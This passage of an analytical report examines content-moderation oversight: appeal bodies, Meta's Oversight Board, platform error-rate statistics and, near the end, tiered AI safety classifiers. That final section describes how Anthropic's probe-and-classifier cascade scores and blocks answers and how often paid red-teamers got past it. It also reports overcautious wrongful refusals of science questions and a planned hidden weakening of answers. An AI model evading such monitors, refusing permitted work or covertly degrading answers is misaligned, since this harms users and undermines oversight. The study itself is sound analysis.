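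According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025, the Centre overturned exactly half of the hate speech decisions it reviewed, counting both decisions to remove posts and decisions to leave them up. The same calculation for the year to March 2026 gives 69%. Moderation may have got worse, but a change in the mix of cases could have produced the same rise.

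The Centre started in 2024 with a one-time grant from the Oversight Board's trust, and it now charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides. There is little sign that the grant has made it lenient with Meta. The fee is a more lasting concern, because users choose which body decides their dispute, and a body that sided with them more often could attract more disputes and more income.

### What happens after a ruling

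Platforms do not consistently tell the Centre whether they have carried out its decisions, so it publishes no overall compliance rate. The partial evidence is discouraging. After more than 1,000 rulings on the three campaign groups' cases, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. Platforms had rejected the others or not replied. In one case from March 2026, a video used AI to attribute false statements about the war in Ukraine to a newsreader. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. Platforms have some excuse for ignoring default decisions, which are made without an outsider judging the post, but much less for ignoring these rulings, because the Centre's staff had reviewed the content in every case.

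Another body, User Rights in Berlin, does publish such figures. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time with TikTok and less than 7% of the time with Meta.

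Before it rules, User Rights also sends the platform the user's explanation and invites a response. In 35.8% of completed cases the platform reversed its decision at that point, though the share was above half for one platform and around 2% for another. Platforms may sometimes reverse a decision just to be rid of the case, but some of the reversed decisions were probably mistakes that became obvious once somebody read the user's explanation.

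## The Oversight Board

Meta rarely follows the recommendations of User Rights, but it has promised in advance to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025) reports that Meta has kept this promise. No law requires Meta to carry out the rulings, and *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* says the Board "exists at the whim of its creator".

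### From appeal to ruling

Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back its contributions. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later. The total is about $1.4 million for each of the Board's 200 or so rulings, though the money also pays for the Board's other work.

The Board had 20 members in mid-2026, from a range of countries and professions, and they serve fixed terms. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) explains how a case reaches them:

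1. A user who has lost an appeal at Meta applies to the Board, within 15 days according to Lawfare's *General Documents*. Meta can also refer cases.
2. The Board's staff filter the appeals, read those that remain and draw up a longlist. A committee of at least five members cuts this to a shortlist.
3. Meta's lawyers check the shortlist. They can exclude cases that the bylaws rule out, such as those where a decision could expose the company to criminal liability.
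4. The committee chooses cases from what is left, by majority vote if necessary.
5. A panel of five, with at least one member from the region most affected, considers Meta's reasons, any statement from the user and comments from the public. It can ask Meta for more information, but Meta may decline.
6. The panel decides, and the full Board reviews the draft. A majority can send the case to a new panel.

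This produces a standard decision. In an expedited case, Meta asks for an urgent ruling and the co-chairs send the case straight to a panel. The Board issues a summary decision when Meta reverses its own decision after the Board has picked the case.

All three types of decision bind Meta, but only on the posts in question. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or the way it enforces them. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days but is free to reject it.

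### One decision for every 8,600 appeals

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), 558,235 cases reached the Board in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The Board issued 65 decisions (32 standard, 31 summary and two expedited), or about one for every 8,600 appeals (0.012%). This ratio is approximate because some decisions concern appeals from the year before and one decision can cover several posts.

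The Board usually disagrees with Meta in the cases it hears. It overturned Meta in 14 of 20 decisions in 2021, according to the Law Society of Ireland, and in nine of 12 in 2022, according to Gizmodo. Meta decided that it had been wrong in another 32 cases in 2022, which brings the total to 41 of 44. The Board looks for cases in which something may have gone wrong, so these figures don't measure Meta's overall error rate, but they do show how much Meta's own appeals can miss. In all 31 summary decisions in 2024, Meta corrected itself only after the Board had picked the case.

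The Board cannot fix many mistakes by hearing cases. If one in ten of the 2024 appeals were justified, Meta would have made about 56,000 mistakes, and 65 rulings could correct roughly 0.1% of them. A somewhat larger Board would not help much either. The 34 standard and expedited decisions filled 170 panel seats, or eight or nine for each of 20 members. Hearing 1% of appeals the same way would require each member to sit on nearly 1,400 panels a year.

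### Making a few cases count

The Board therefore picks cases that could affect many other people. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) gives priority to issues that could set a precedent, affect a substantial number of users and reflect a range of regions and languages. The shopkeeper will almost certainly not get a hearing, but a ruling on someone else's post could still help her. For example, after a recommendation from the Board, Meta audited its lists of banned slurs in 22 countries that held elections in 2024.

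Some cases reveal procedures that users could not have known about. The Board's opinion on cross-check is the best-known example, but its cases on drill music and Abdullah Öcalan also exposed problems with how Meta handled requests from governments. Meta now tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request and, where the law allows, which part of the government asked. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

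A change to the rules can affect far more people than a ruling. In early 2022 the Board urged Meta to consider alternatives to its usual penalties. Three years later, Meta began letting people avoid a strike the first time they broke a less serious rule if they completed a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in the first three months and more than 80% finished it, so about 2.4 million avoided a strike. These are Meta's figures, and they don't show how many of those strikes would have been deserved.

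### Commitments and demonstrated changes

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations. Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of them. Exploring a recommendation may not lead to implementing it. For example, after three years Meta was still assessing the proposal to split the cross-check lists.

The Board keeps its own count and asks Meta for proof. These were its figures in August 2025:

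| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published evidence shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

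Only about a third of the recommendations had led to a change that the Board could confirm, even in part. The Board does not always separate confirmed changes from unconfirmed ones. In its five-year report, it wrote that Meta had implemented 75% of its recommendations, which is close to the total for the first four rows of the table.

Meta also closes recommendations that have not met the Board's criteria. The Board had asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers, journalists and civil society groups could continue their work with the Meta Content Library, a tool for studying public posts. In its report for late 2025, Meta marked the recommendation complete, citing improvements to the tool and continuing talks with its users, but no survey.

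Even when Meta changes a rule, the effect is hard to measure. One of the best-documented examples is its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta treated the word as praise whenever someone applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals, and it removed more posts for "shaheed" than for any other word. The Board objected that the word has many uses, including in news reports. In 2024 it recommended that Meta allow the word unless the post contained signals of violence or praised a listed person or group. Meta adopted most of this advice.

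The Board's data team then used the Meta Content Library to count posts with more than 50,000 views that contained the word. The daily number was 19.5% higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The rule change probably contributed, but the analysis had no comparison group, and the news also changed. Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah in late September 2024 and the leader of Hamas in October, which would have led many people to write about martyrs under any rule. The count also does not measure how many of the extra posts glorified violence.

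Another apparent success, letting people add context to their appeals, is harder to interpret. The Board had asked Meta to let people say easily in an appeal that they had posted something as satire or to condemn hate speech. Meta introduced a way to add context in 2023. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals over hate speech removals, and 80% of the people appealing used the feature. Yet in October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that users did not appear able to explain their appeals. These could both be true if most people were choosing a reason from a list. It is also unclear from the 80% figure whether the extra context changed any decisions.

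### The ruling on Donald Trump

The case that made the Board famous also showed the limits of its power. Facebook asked the Board whether it had been right to suspend Trump indefinitely after the Capitol attack. In May 2021 the Board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that followed clear rules.

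This was a reasonable way to stop Facebook from inventing punishments, but it returned the main decision to the company. Facebook set the suspension at two years, then decided on its own to let Trump return. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* says the Board "punted" the decision.

The Board's recommendations in the case had mixed results. Meta created its Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022 at the Board's request, but the protocol did not stop the fake Haifa video three years later. The Board had also asked Meta to publish the number of accounts it restricts, by region and country. In March 2026 Meta closed that recommendation as partly implemented, citing reports that cover the EU.

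Meta can also change the rules the Board is reviewing. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, which took the Board by surprise, according to Platformer. A divided Board later upheld Meta's decisions to leave up posts in two cases involving anti-trans rhetoric.

### Criticism, and how the Board responds

Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's creation, told Platformer that the Board's funding "limits their willingness to push back", partly because some members would not want to lose a good salary. The Board replies that its members have fixed terms and that Meta cannot withdraw money already committed. These safeguards protect a panel about to rule against Meta, but the Board still depends on Meta for its next round of funding.

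The Board's record gives some support to both sides. It often overturns Meta's decisions, and it publicly rebuked the company over the 2025 rule changes. But Platformer noted that the Board had been silent about a series of revelations that year, including reports that Meta's rules had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, agreed that the Board could speak more generally and thought comparisons with a court had held it back. The Board has since become more outspoken. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections that was not part of any case. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the statement followed failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil.

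The Board also depends on Meta for information. Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* reports that the company does not always share internal data, so the Board sometimes has to infer the effects of its recommendations from public posts. The Board says it never gets as much access as it would like, but gets more than any other outside body. This is a fair defence of having the Board, but Meta still has some control over the evidence outsiders use to judge it.

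Rulings can take most of a year. The Scottish councillor's case ended in September 2026, about ten months after someone posted the fake video. By then, anyone the video was likely to mislead had probably already seen it. Meta answers that it designed the Board to deliberate carefully and consult experts. The Board introduced expedited decisions for urgent cases in 2023, but it issued only two in 2024, both about the violence after Venezuela's election.

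Critics also complain that the Board hears too few cases. Carozza largely accepts this. He told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on individual posts mattered much in themselves, and that the Board needs to connect them to wider problems. He thinks this works best outside the United States, where the Board takes cases that the American press would probably ignore. Klonick gave the Board a C but credited it with giving campaign groups a public way to raise problems, when previously they had needed to know someone at Facebook.

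### An uncertain future

In May 2026 Meta committed another $13 million (heise online, *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*), enough to keep the Board running through 2028. An earlier commitment had provided at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). If the $13 million has to cover all of 2028, the Board will have less than half the earlier annual amount to spend. Tolomia adds, citing Engadget, that Meta had transferred only half of the year's funding while talks about the Board's future continued.

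Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta may stop funding the Board altogether after 2028. Its sources said Meta was referring fewer cases and the Board's staff expected more layoffs. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

The Board would like to work with other companies, including AI developers, but this would require changes to its legal documents. Meta has so far declined to proceed, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. No other platform has set up a similar body or joined this one, so it is unclear how many others would pay for the Board's services.

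The Board's work for Meta has expanded to include its first review of how the company disables accounts. In June 2026 it raised "due process concerns", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Such reviews could fill an important gap, because Meta gives the EU's dispute bodies very little information about suspended accounts.

The Board's early access to Meta's language-model reviewers could matter even more. A mistake in a model's instructions can affect millions of posts, and the Board may be able to point it out while Meta is still deploying the system. But the access is confidential and depends on Meta's cooperation, so the public will learn only what the Board can publish.

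## What published error rates measure

Appeals and Oversight Board cases reveal individual mistakes, but only those that somebody contests. Rechecks of randomly chosen removals can also find mistakes that nobody contests, and Meta first published worldwide results from such rechecks in December 2025.

### How Meta estimates its precision

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples posts it has acted on, in several languages, and has people relabel each one as violating or harmless. It may use two labellers, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta reports the resulting precision as a range to account for sampling error.

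The width of that range depends on the sample size, which Meta does not give there. If the true precision is 91%, 95% of estimates from samples of 1,000 posts would fall between 89.2% and 92.8%. For samples of 10,000 posts, the range would be 90.4% to 91.6%.

A larger sample does not correct for labelling mistakes. Suppose the true precision is 91% and a single labeller misjudges 5% of both harmless and violating posts. The measured precision would be about 87%. Adding a second labeller and a tiebreaker with the same error rate would raise it to 90.4%, provided that their mistakes are independent. In practice, labellers often misjudge the same posts, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

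Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company also estimates the number of wrongful removals, calculating it separately for each type of violation and adding up the results because the types differ so much in size. On Facebook, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals were 95% correct and 8 million removals for violence and incitement were only 60% correct, overall precision would still be 94%, even though two in five of the posts removed for violence and incitement had broken no rule.

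### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives the company's counts of wrongful removals as at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

Meta described these mistakes in two ways. About one removal in ten was wrong, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both statements are true, because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. If precision was exactly 90% and 87%, and if "hundreds of billions" of posts means 200 billion, the figures work out like this:

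| Wrongful removals as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything Meta removed | about 490 million | 11%, or one in nine |
| Everything people posted | 200 billion | 0.026%, or one in 3,800 |

The first share is much more useful for judging the quality of Meta's decisions, because it is the chance that a given removal was a mistake. The second is the chance that any given post will be wrongly removed. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so the second share would have been below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

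In the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported a similar rate of mistakes, except that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period", whose length it did not give. Facebook had been averaging about 400,000 wrongful removals a day, so the bug could have added at least that many on Facebook each day it lasted. Yet a full week of doubled mistakes would have lowered a quarterly precision of 90% only to 89.3%, so a short failure can affect many people and barely change a quarterly average.

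Meta reported that precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The change on Facebook is small. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, a substantial improvement if the measurement stayed the same. Better decisions could explain the drop, but so could a larger share of spam among the removals or more accurate labelling. Meta's estimate for December 2024 is not a reliable baseline because it excluded large spam attacks.

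### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today (2026). The figure for the previous six months, in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), was 99.2%. If both figures are taken at face value, the share of wrong decisions tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%.

The method or the scope may have changed instead. Reported removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million between the two periods, which suggests that TikTok had begun counting more kinds of content. In its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023), TikTok also treated the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automation. If the 99.2% was still based on appeals, every wrongful removal that nobody contested would have counted as correct. Social Media Today reports that TikTok automated 94.1% of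 removals in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for how often the software was right.

At 97.6% accuracy, TikTok's software would have made about 2.5 million wrongful removals in the second half of 2025. In the same six months, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The two numbers are compatible because complaints can also concern other decisions, such as account bans, but 2.4% is clearly not the error rate of TikTok's moderation as a whole.

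### Why the European figures don't allow a ranking

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their DSA reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall for automated removals. It leaves the method to each company, which must describe it. Trujillo and colleagues collected the first results, for the second half of 2025. These are some of them:

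| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, so it depends on whether a company counts the harmless posts it rightly left alone as decisions. If the company counts them, accuracy is almost worthless, because a system that removed nothing would be 99.7% accurate on a platform where 0.3% of posts break a rule. Facebook's 100% accuracy makes sense alongside its 52% recall only if the company counted those harmless posts.

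TikTok's reported accuracy apparently does not count many harmless posts that were correctly left up. For every 100 violating posts, its recall implies 93.8 correct removals and 6.2 misses, and its precision implies about 2.3 wrongful removals. That makes 93.8 correct decisions out of 102.3, or 91.7%, which is almost exactly the accuracy TikTok reported. Including a large number of harmless posts correctly left up would have raised that figure.

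The same arithmetic shows that Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of decisions. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of about 90% before counting harmless posts that stayed up, and counting them could only raise it. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%.

Recall is even less comparable. TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% equals the share of violating content that its software acted on without human review. TikTok probably divided the violations its software handled by all the violations it found, which would leave out any video that both software and people missed. Facebook must have calculated recall differently, unless its moderation changed abruptly, because automation accounted for about 81% of its removals in the first half of 2025 and its reported recall was 52%. YouTube's figure, read literally, would mean that its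 software missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violating items. YouTube has relied on software to flag videos for years, so it more likely used an unusual denominator.

A single company can have several error rates. Meta's 96% for Facebook covers automated removals in the EU, while its figure of just over 90% covers people and software worldwide. Six months earlier, Meta had instead reported that it later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined. It warned that some reversed actions were not errors and that it does not reverse every error. A 4.1% reversal rate corresponds to 95.9% precision, so the newer 96% may come from a similar calculation, though the match could be a coincidence.

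The rate for ordinary Facebook posts varied by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Spanish at 20.6% and Italian at 23.1%. All 24 languages were above the overall rate of 4.1%, because the overall rate also covers other automated actions. Meta's software closed more than 100 million Facebook accounts in those six months, mostly for breaking its rules on account integrity. A user could therefore learn almost nothing from the overall rate about how reliably Facebook judges posts in Italian.

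Companies also disagree about what counts as automated. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) examined 439 million moderation decisions that platforms had reported to an EU database and found the reporting inconsistent. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions in the database as free of automation, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated.

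Even the number of moderation decisions is harder to compare across platforms than the European Commission has suggested. Its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the new template makes this comparison easy, but companies' own reports and the DSA Transparency Database give very different counts of the actions platforms took on their own initiative against users' content for breaking their terms. YouTube's report counted 30 million such actions, while the database counted 170,000. TikTok's report counted 259 million, while the database counted 169 million.

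### What precision leaves out

Suppose people publish 1,000 posts that break a platform's rules, and the platform removes 500 posts with 91% precision. It removes 455 violations and 45 harmless posts, and misses 545 violations. Another platform with the same number of violations that removed 1,000 posts at the same precision would miss only 90. Both would report 91% precision, the figure Facebook reached in 2026.

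Precision can also rise because a platform removes fewer posts. If the first platform removes only 300 posts, with 95% precision, wrongful removals drop from 45 to 15 but misses rise from 545 to 715. Meta's higher thresholds since early 2025 would have worked in the same direction.

### The first tier sets a ceiling

In a cascade, reviewers can only catch what reaches them. Suppose that a classifier forwards 60% of violations and that reviewers recognise 90% of those:

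0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

The platform catches 54% of violations. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 60%, because the other 40% never enter the queue. A classifier that forwarded 80% of violations would raise the total to 72% with the same reviewers. The queue would be longer, because the classifier would probably forward more harmless posts too.

Each additional tier further lowers the share of violations that the platform catches. If frontline reviewers escalate half of the violations that only specialists may remove, and the specialists recognise 90% of those, the platform catches 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.90, or 27%. Rules that Meta enforces only on escalation can therefore fail often even when its specialists are good.

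Adding a separate route into the review queue helps more than improving the reviewers. If user reports bring in a quarter of the violations that the classifier missed, the share reaching reviewers rises from 60% to 70%, and reviewers who recognise 90% of those would catch 63% of all violations. The benefit is smaller when users overlook the same things as the classifier, as they may with coded language.

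An audit of the reviewers would show none of this. It would correctly find that they recognise nine in ten violations, and a manager might mistake that rate for the performance of the whole system.

### Checking posts that nobody flagged

Estimating recall requires checking posts that the cascade left alone, and the sample must be large because few of those posts break a rule. Suppose 3,000 of a million posts break a rule and the cascade catches 54% of them. About 1,380 violations remain among roughly 998,000 posts. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain one or two violations on average, and about one time in four it would contain none.

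A sample of 100,000 would contain about 138 violations, give or take 23, which is enough to place recall between about 50% and 59%. Reviewing the sample at a minute per post would take nearly 1,700 hours. A platform can save time by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and weighting the results. If it checks one in 100 high-scoring posts and one in 10,000 of the rest, each violation in the first group stands for 100 and each in the second for 10,000. But two or three violations found among the low-scoring posts can then change the estimate substantially.

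Before fully launching a new automated tool, Meta runs it in a mode that only records what it would have done, and people assess those decisions against current content. Meta also audits a random sample of past decisions, but these audits reveal misses only if the sample includes decisions to take no action.

Measuring prevalence provides a random audit of this kind. The company draws a random sample of views and has people label the post seen in each one, whether or not anyone had flagged it. Estimating a prevalence of 0.2% to within 0.005 percentage points would require a simple random sample of about three million views, though weighting can reduce that number.

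Sampling views also makes a post with 10,000 views 10,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The result therefore does not yield recall, which is based on posts rather than views. The European Commission's template asks for a measure of exposure, such as a percentage of views, but companies answer in a text box and can each choose their own measure.

### When the labels change

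Measured prevalence depends on the people who label the sample, and because violations are rare, small changes in their labelling can change it substantially. Suppose 0.10% of views are of posts that break a rule, but labellers miss 30% of these. Measured prevalence is then 0.07%. If better training reduces the share they miss to 5%, measured prevalence rises to 0.095%, although nothing on the platform has changed. Wrongly marking harmless views as violations matters even more, since doing so for one harmless view in 2,000 adds 0.05 percentage points.

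Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training. If Meta is right, the third-quarter figure was too low, and the figures for previous years may have been too.

The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook are harder to follow, since Meta has given a different main reason for each recent movement:

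| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| First, 2025 | about 0.09% | Partly its effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in training and labelling |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each explanation is plausible. Instagram's figure for the same category also rose by 0.05 points in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if more violent news was circulating. But an outsider can't tell how much of the doubling since early 2025 Facebook users would have noticed. That uncertainty weakens Meta's argument that it cut wrongful removals while prevalence stayed consistent in most areas, because changes in labelling affected some of the exceptions.

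Meta could separate the two effects by having people relabel part of an old sample under the new procedure and publishing both results. This would be especially useful now that the company is using AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the model that removes posts, a coded insult that both miss will stay up, and the audit will count it as harmless.

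## Tiered review of AI outputs

Because a chatbot replies within seconds, AI companies leave the first decisions to software. People review cases later, mainly to decide what should happen to the user's account.

### Two automatic tiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the cascade that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A shopkeeper might ask Claude which solvent removes spray paint from steel and which cleaning products she must never mix with it.

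1. As Claude writes its answer, a linear probe scores it. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has to compute anyway, so it costs almost nothing. The system uses a moving average of the scores, so one alarming word has little effect.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on a smaller Claude model reads the question and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

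The list of dangerous mixtures might set off the probe, but the classifier would probably recognise that she wants to avoid poisonous fumes.

The combined score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's log-odds scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, just below even odds. On social media platforms, a later reviewer's verdict usually replaces the earlier one. Averaging works here because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

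Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in every 110 escalated exchanges. On Facebook and Instagram, 5.5% of posts would be more than ten billion a quarter, which no human workforce could read.

An earlier version used a small classifier as its first tier and passed about 10% of exchanges to a second classifier that needed roughly three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, 100 exchanges take 100 units in the first tier and 30 in the second, so the first tier accounts for 77% of the total. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges cuts the total from 130 units to about 16.5. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham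 and colleagues report.

They also paid people to attack each system:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
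| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is certain, but the safety gain is less so. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious failures on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of one or none.

Most of the apparent drop in refusals came from something other than the cascade, such as better training or a different way of counting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original design increased computation by 23.7% and, based on 5,000 conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with that 0.38-point increase, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

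OpenAI's biology cascade starts with a simpler test, a fast classifier that determines only whether content relates to biology, according to a description that Cunningham and colleagues quote. A monitor that uses more compute then examines what the classifier passes on. A topic is easier to recognise than a dangerous purpose, so the classifier should miss little dangerous content, but it also sends students' biology homework questions to the second tier.

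### Who gets the wrongful refusals

The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. But scientists may face a much higher rate than other users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows how uneven the effect can be. Vals AI, which tests models, ran Claude Fable 5 with an optional setting that retries refused requests on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Counting the retried requests as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. The safeguards must have stopped more than a third of these questions. The overall score hid this problem, just as Meta's overall reversal rate hid the much higher rate for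 Facebook posts in Italian.

Anthropic has since reduced wrongful refusals, according to its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies a new model). However, it deliberately kept a wide safety margin, in line with the threshold rule, because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity and a miss could therefore do more harm. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses.

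Anthropic also offers some users a way around this problem. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This arrangement depends partly on who the user is, as Meta's cross-check does, but Anthropic accepts applications and Meta does not.

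Some safeguards weaken an answer without refusing it, much as a platform demotes a post. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's original plan to make Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced language models, which the company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users would not have known when this was happening, so they could not have challenged it. Anthropic then corrected this by changing the safeguard so that flagged requests visibly go to Opus 4.8.

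### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes a review process much like a social media platform's. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag suspicious conversations and accounts. Trained staff then read the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to judge risk, and tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

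This gives reviewers more context than many of their counterparts at Meta, who might see only the shopkeeper's photograph and caption. But OpenAI's post gives no figures for how many conversations reviewers read, how long cases wait or how long reviewers spend on each one, so it is impossible to tell whether they face the pressure that Gray and Zaicev described at Facebook.

OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes an automated system that handles less serious cases by counting each account's violations and sending warnings. Repeated misuse can lead to a ban. According to the report, human reviewers typically identify the individual violations that lead to a ban.

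Hash matching needed little adaptation for chatbots, because users upload files to them too. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Hash matches accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%.

User reports are much less useful for private chats. Anyone who sees the shopkeeper's post can report it, but nobody but the user normally sees a conversation with ChatGPT, and a user who wants dangerous help has no reason to report it. AI developers therefore lack one of the ways platforms find violations that their software misses.

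Even people who report a problem may get no reply. In a September 2025 test, researchers posing as a 13-year-old sent OpenAI 20 reports about harmful answers. They received one reply in two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and someone may have read the other reports without replying.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

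Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Automated review flagged the conversations and passed them to staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. The Standard adds that some saw signs of real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, but they decided against it.

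The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company considered referring the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that it did not meet the threshold for referral, and banned the account. The Decoder quotes a spokesperson describing that threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

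On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says that company representatives met its officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention the account.

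Unlike the fake Haifa video, this case reached people with the authority to act, and the outcome depended on the threshold they applied. The attack came almost eight months after the conversations, so it was not imminent in June 2025 in any ordinary sense. A reviewer could have been convinced that Van Rootselaar would eventually attack someone and still have concluded that the case did not meet the threshold.

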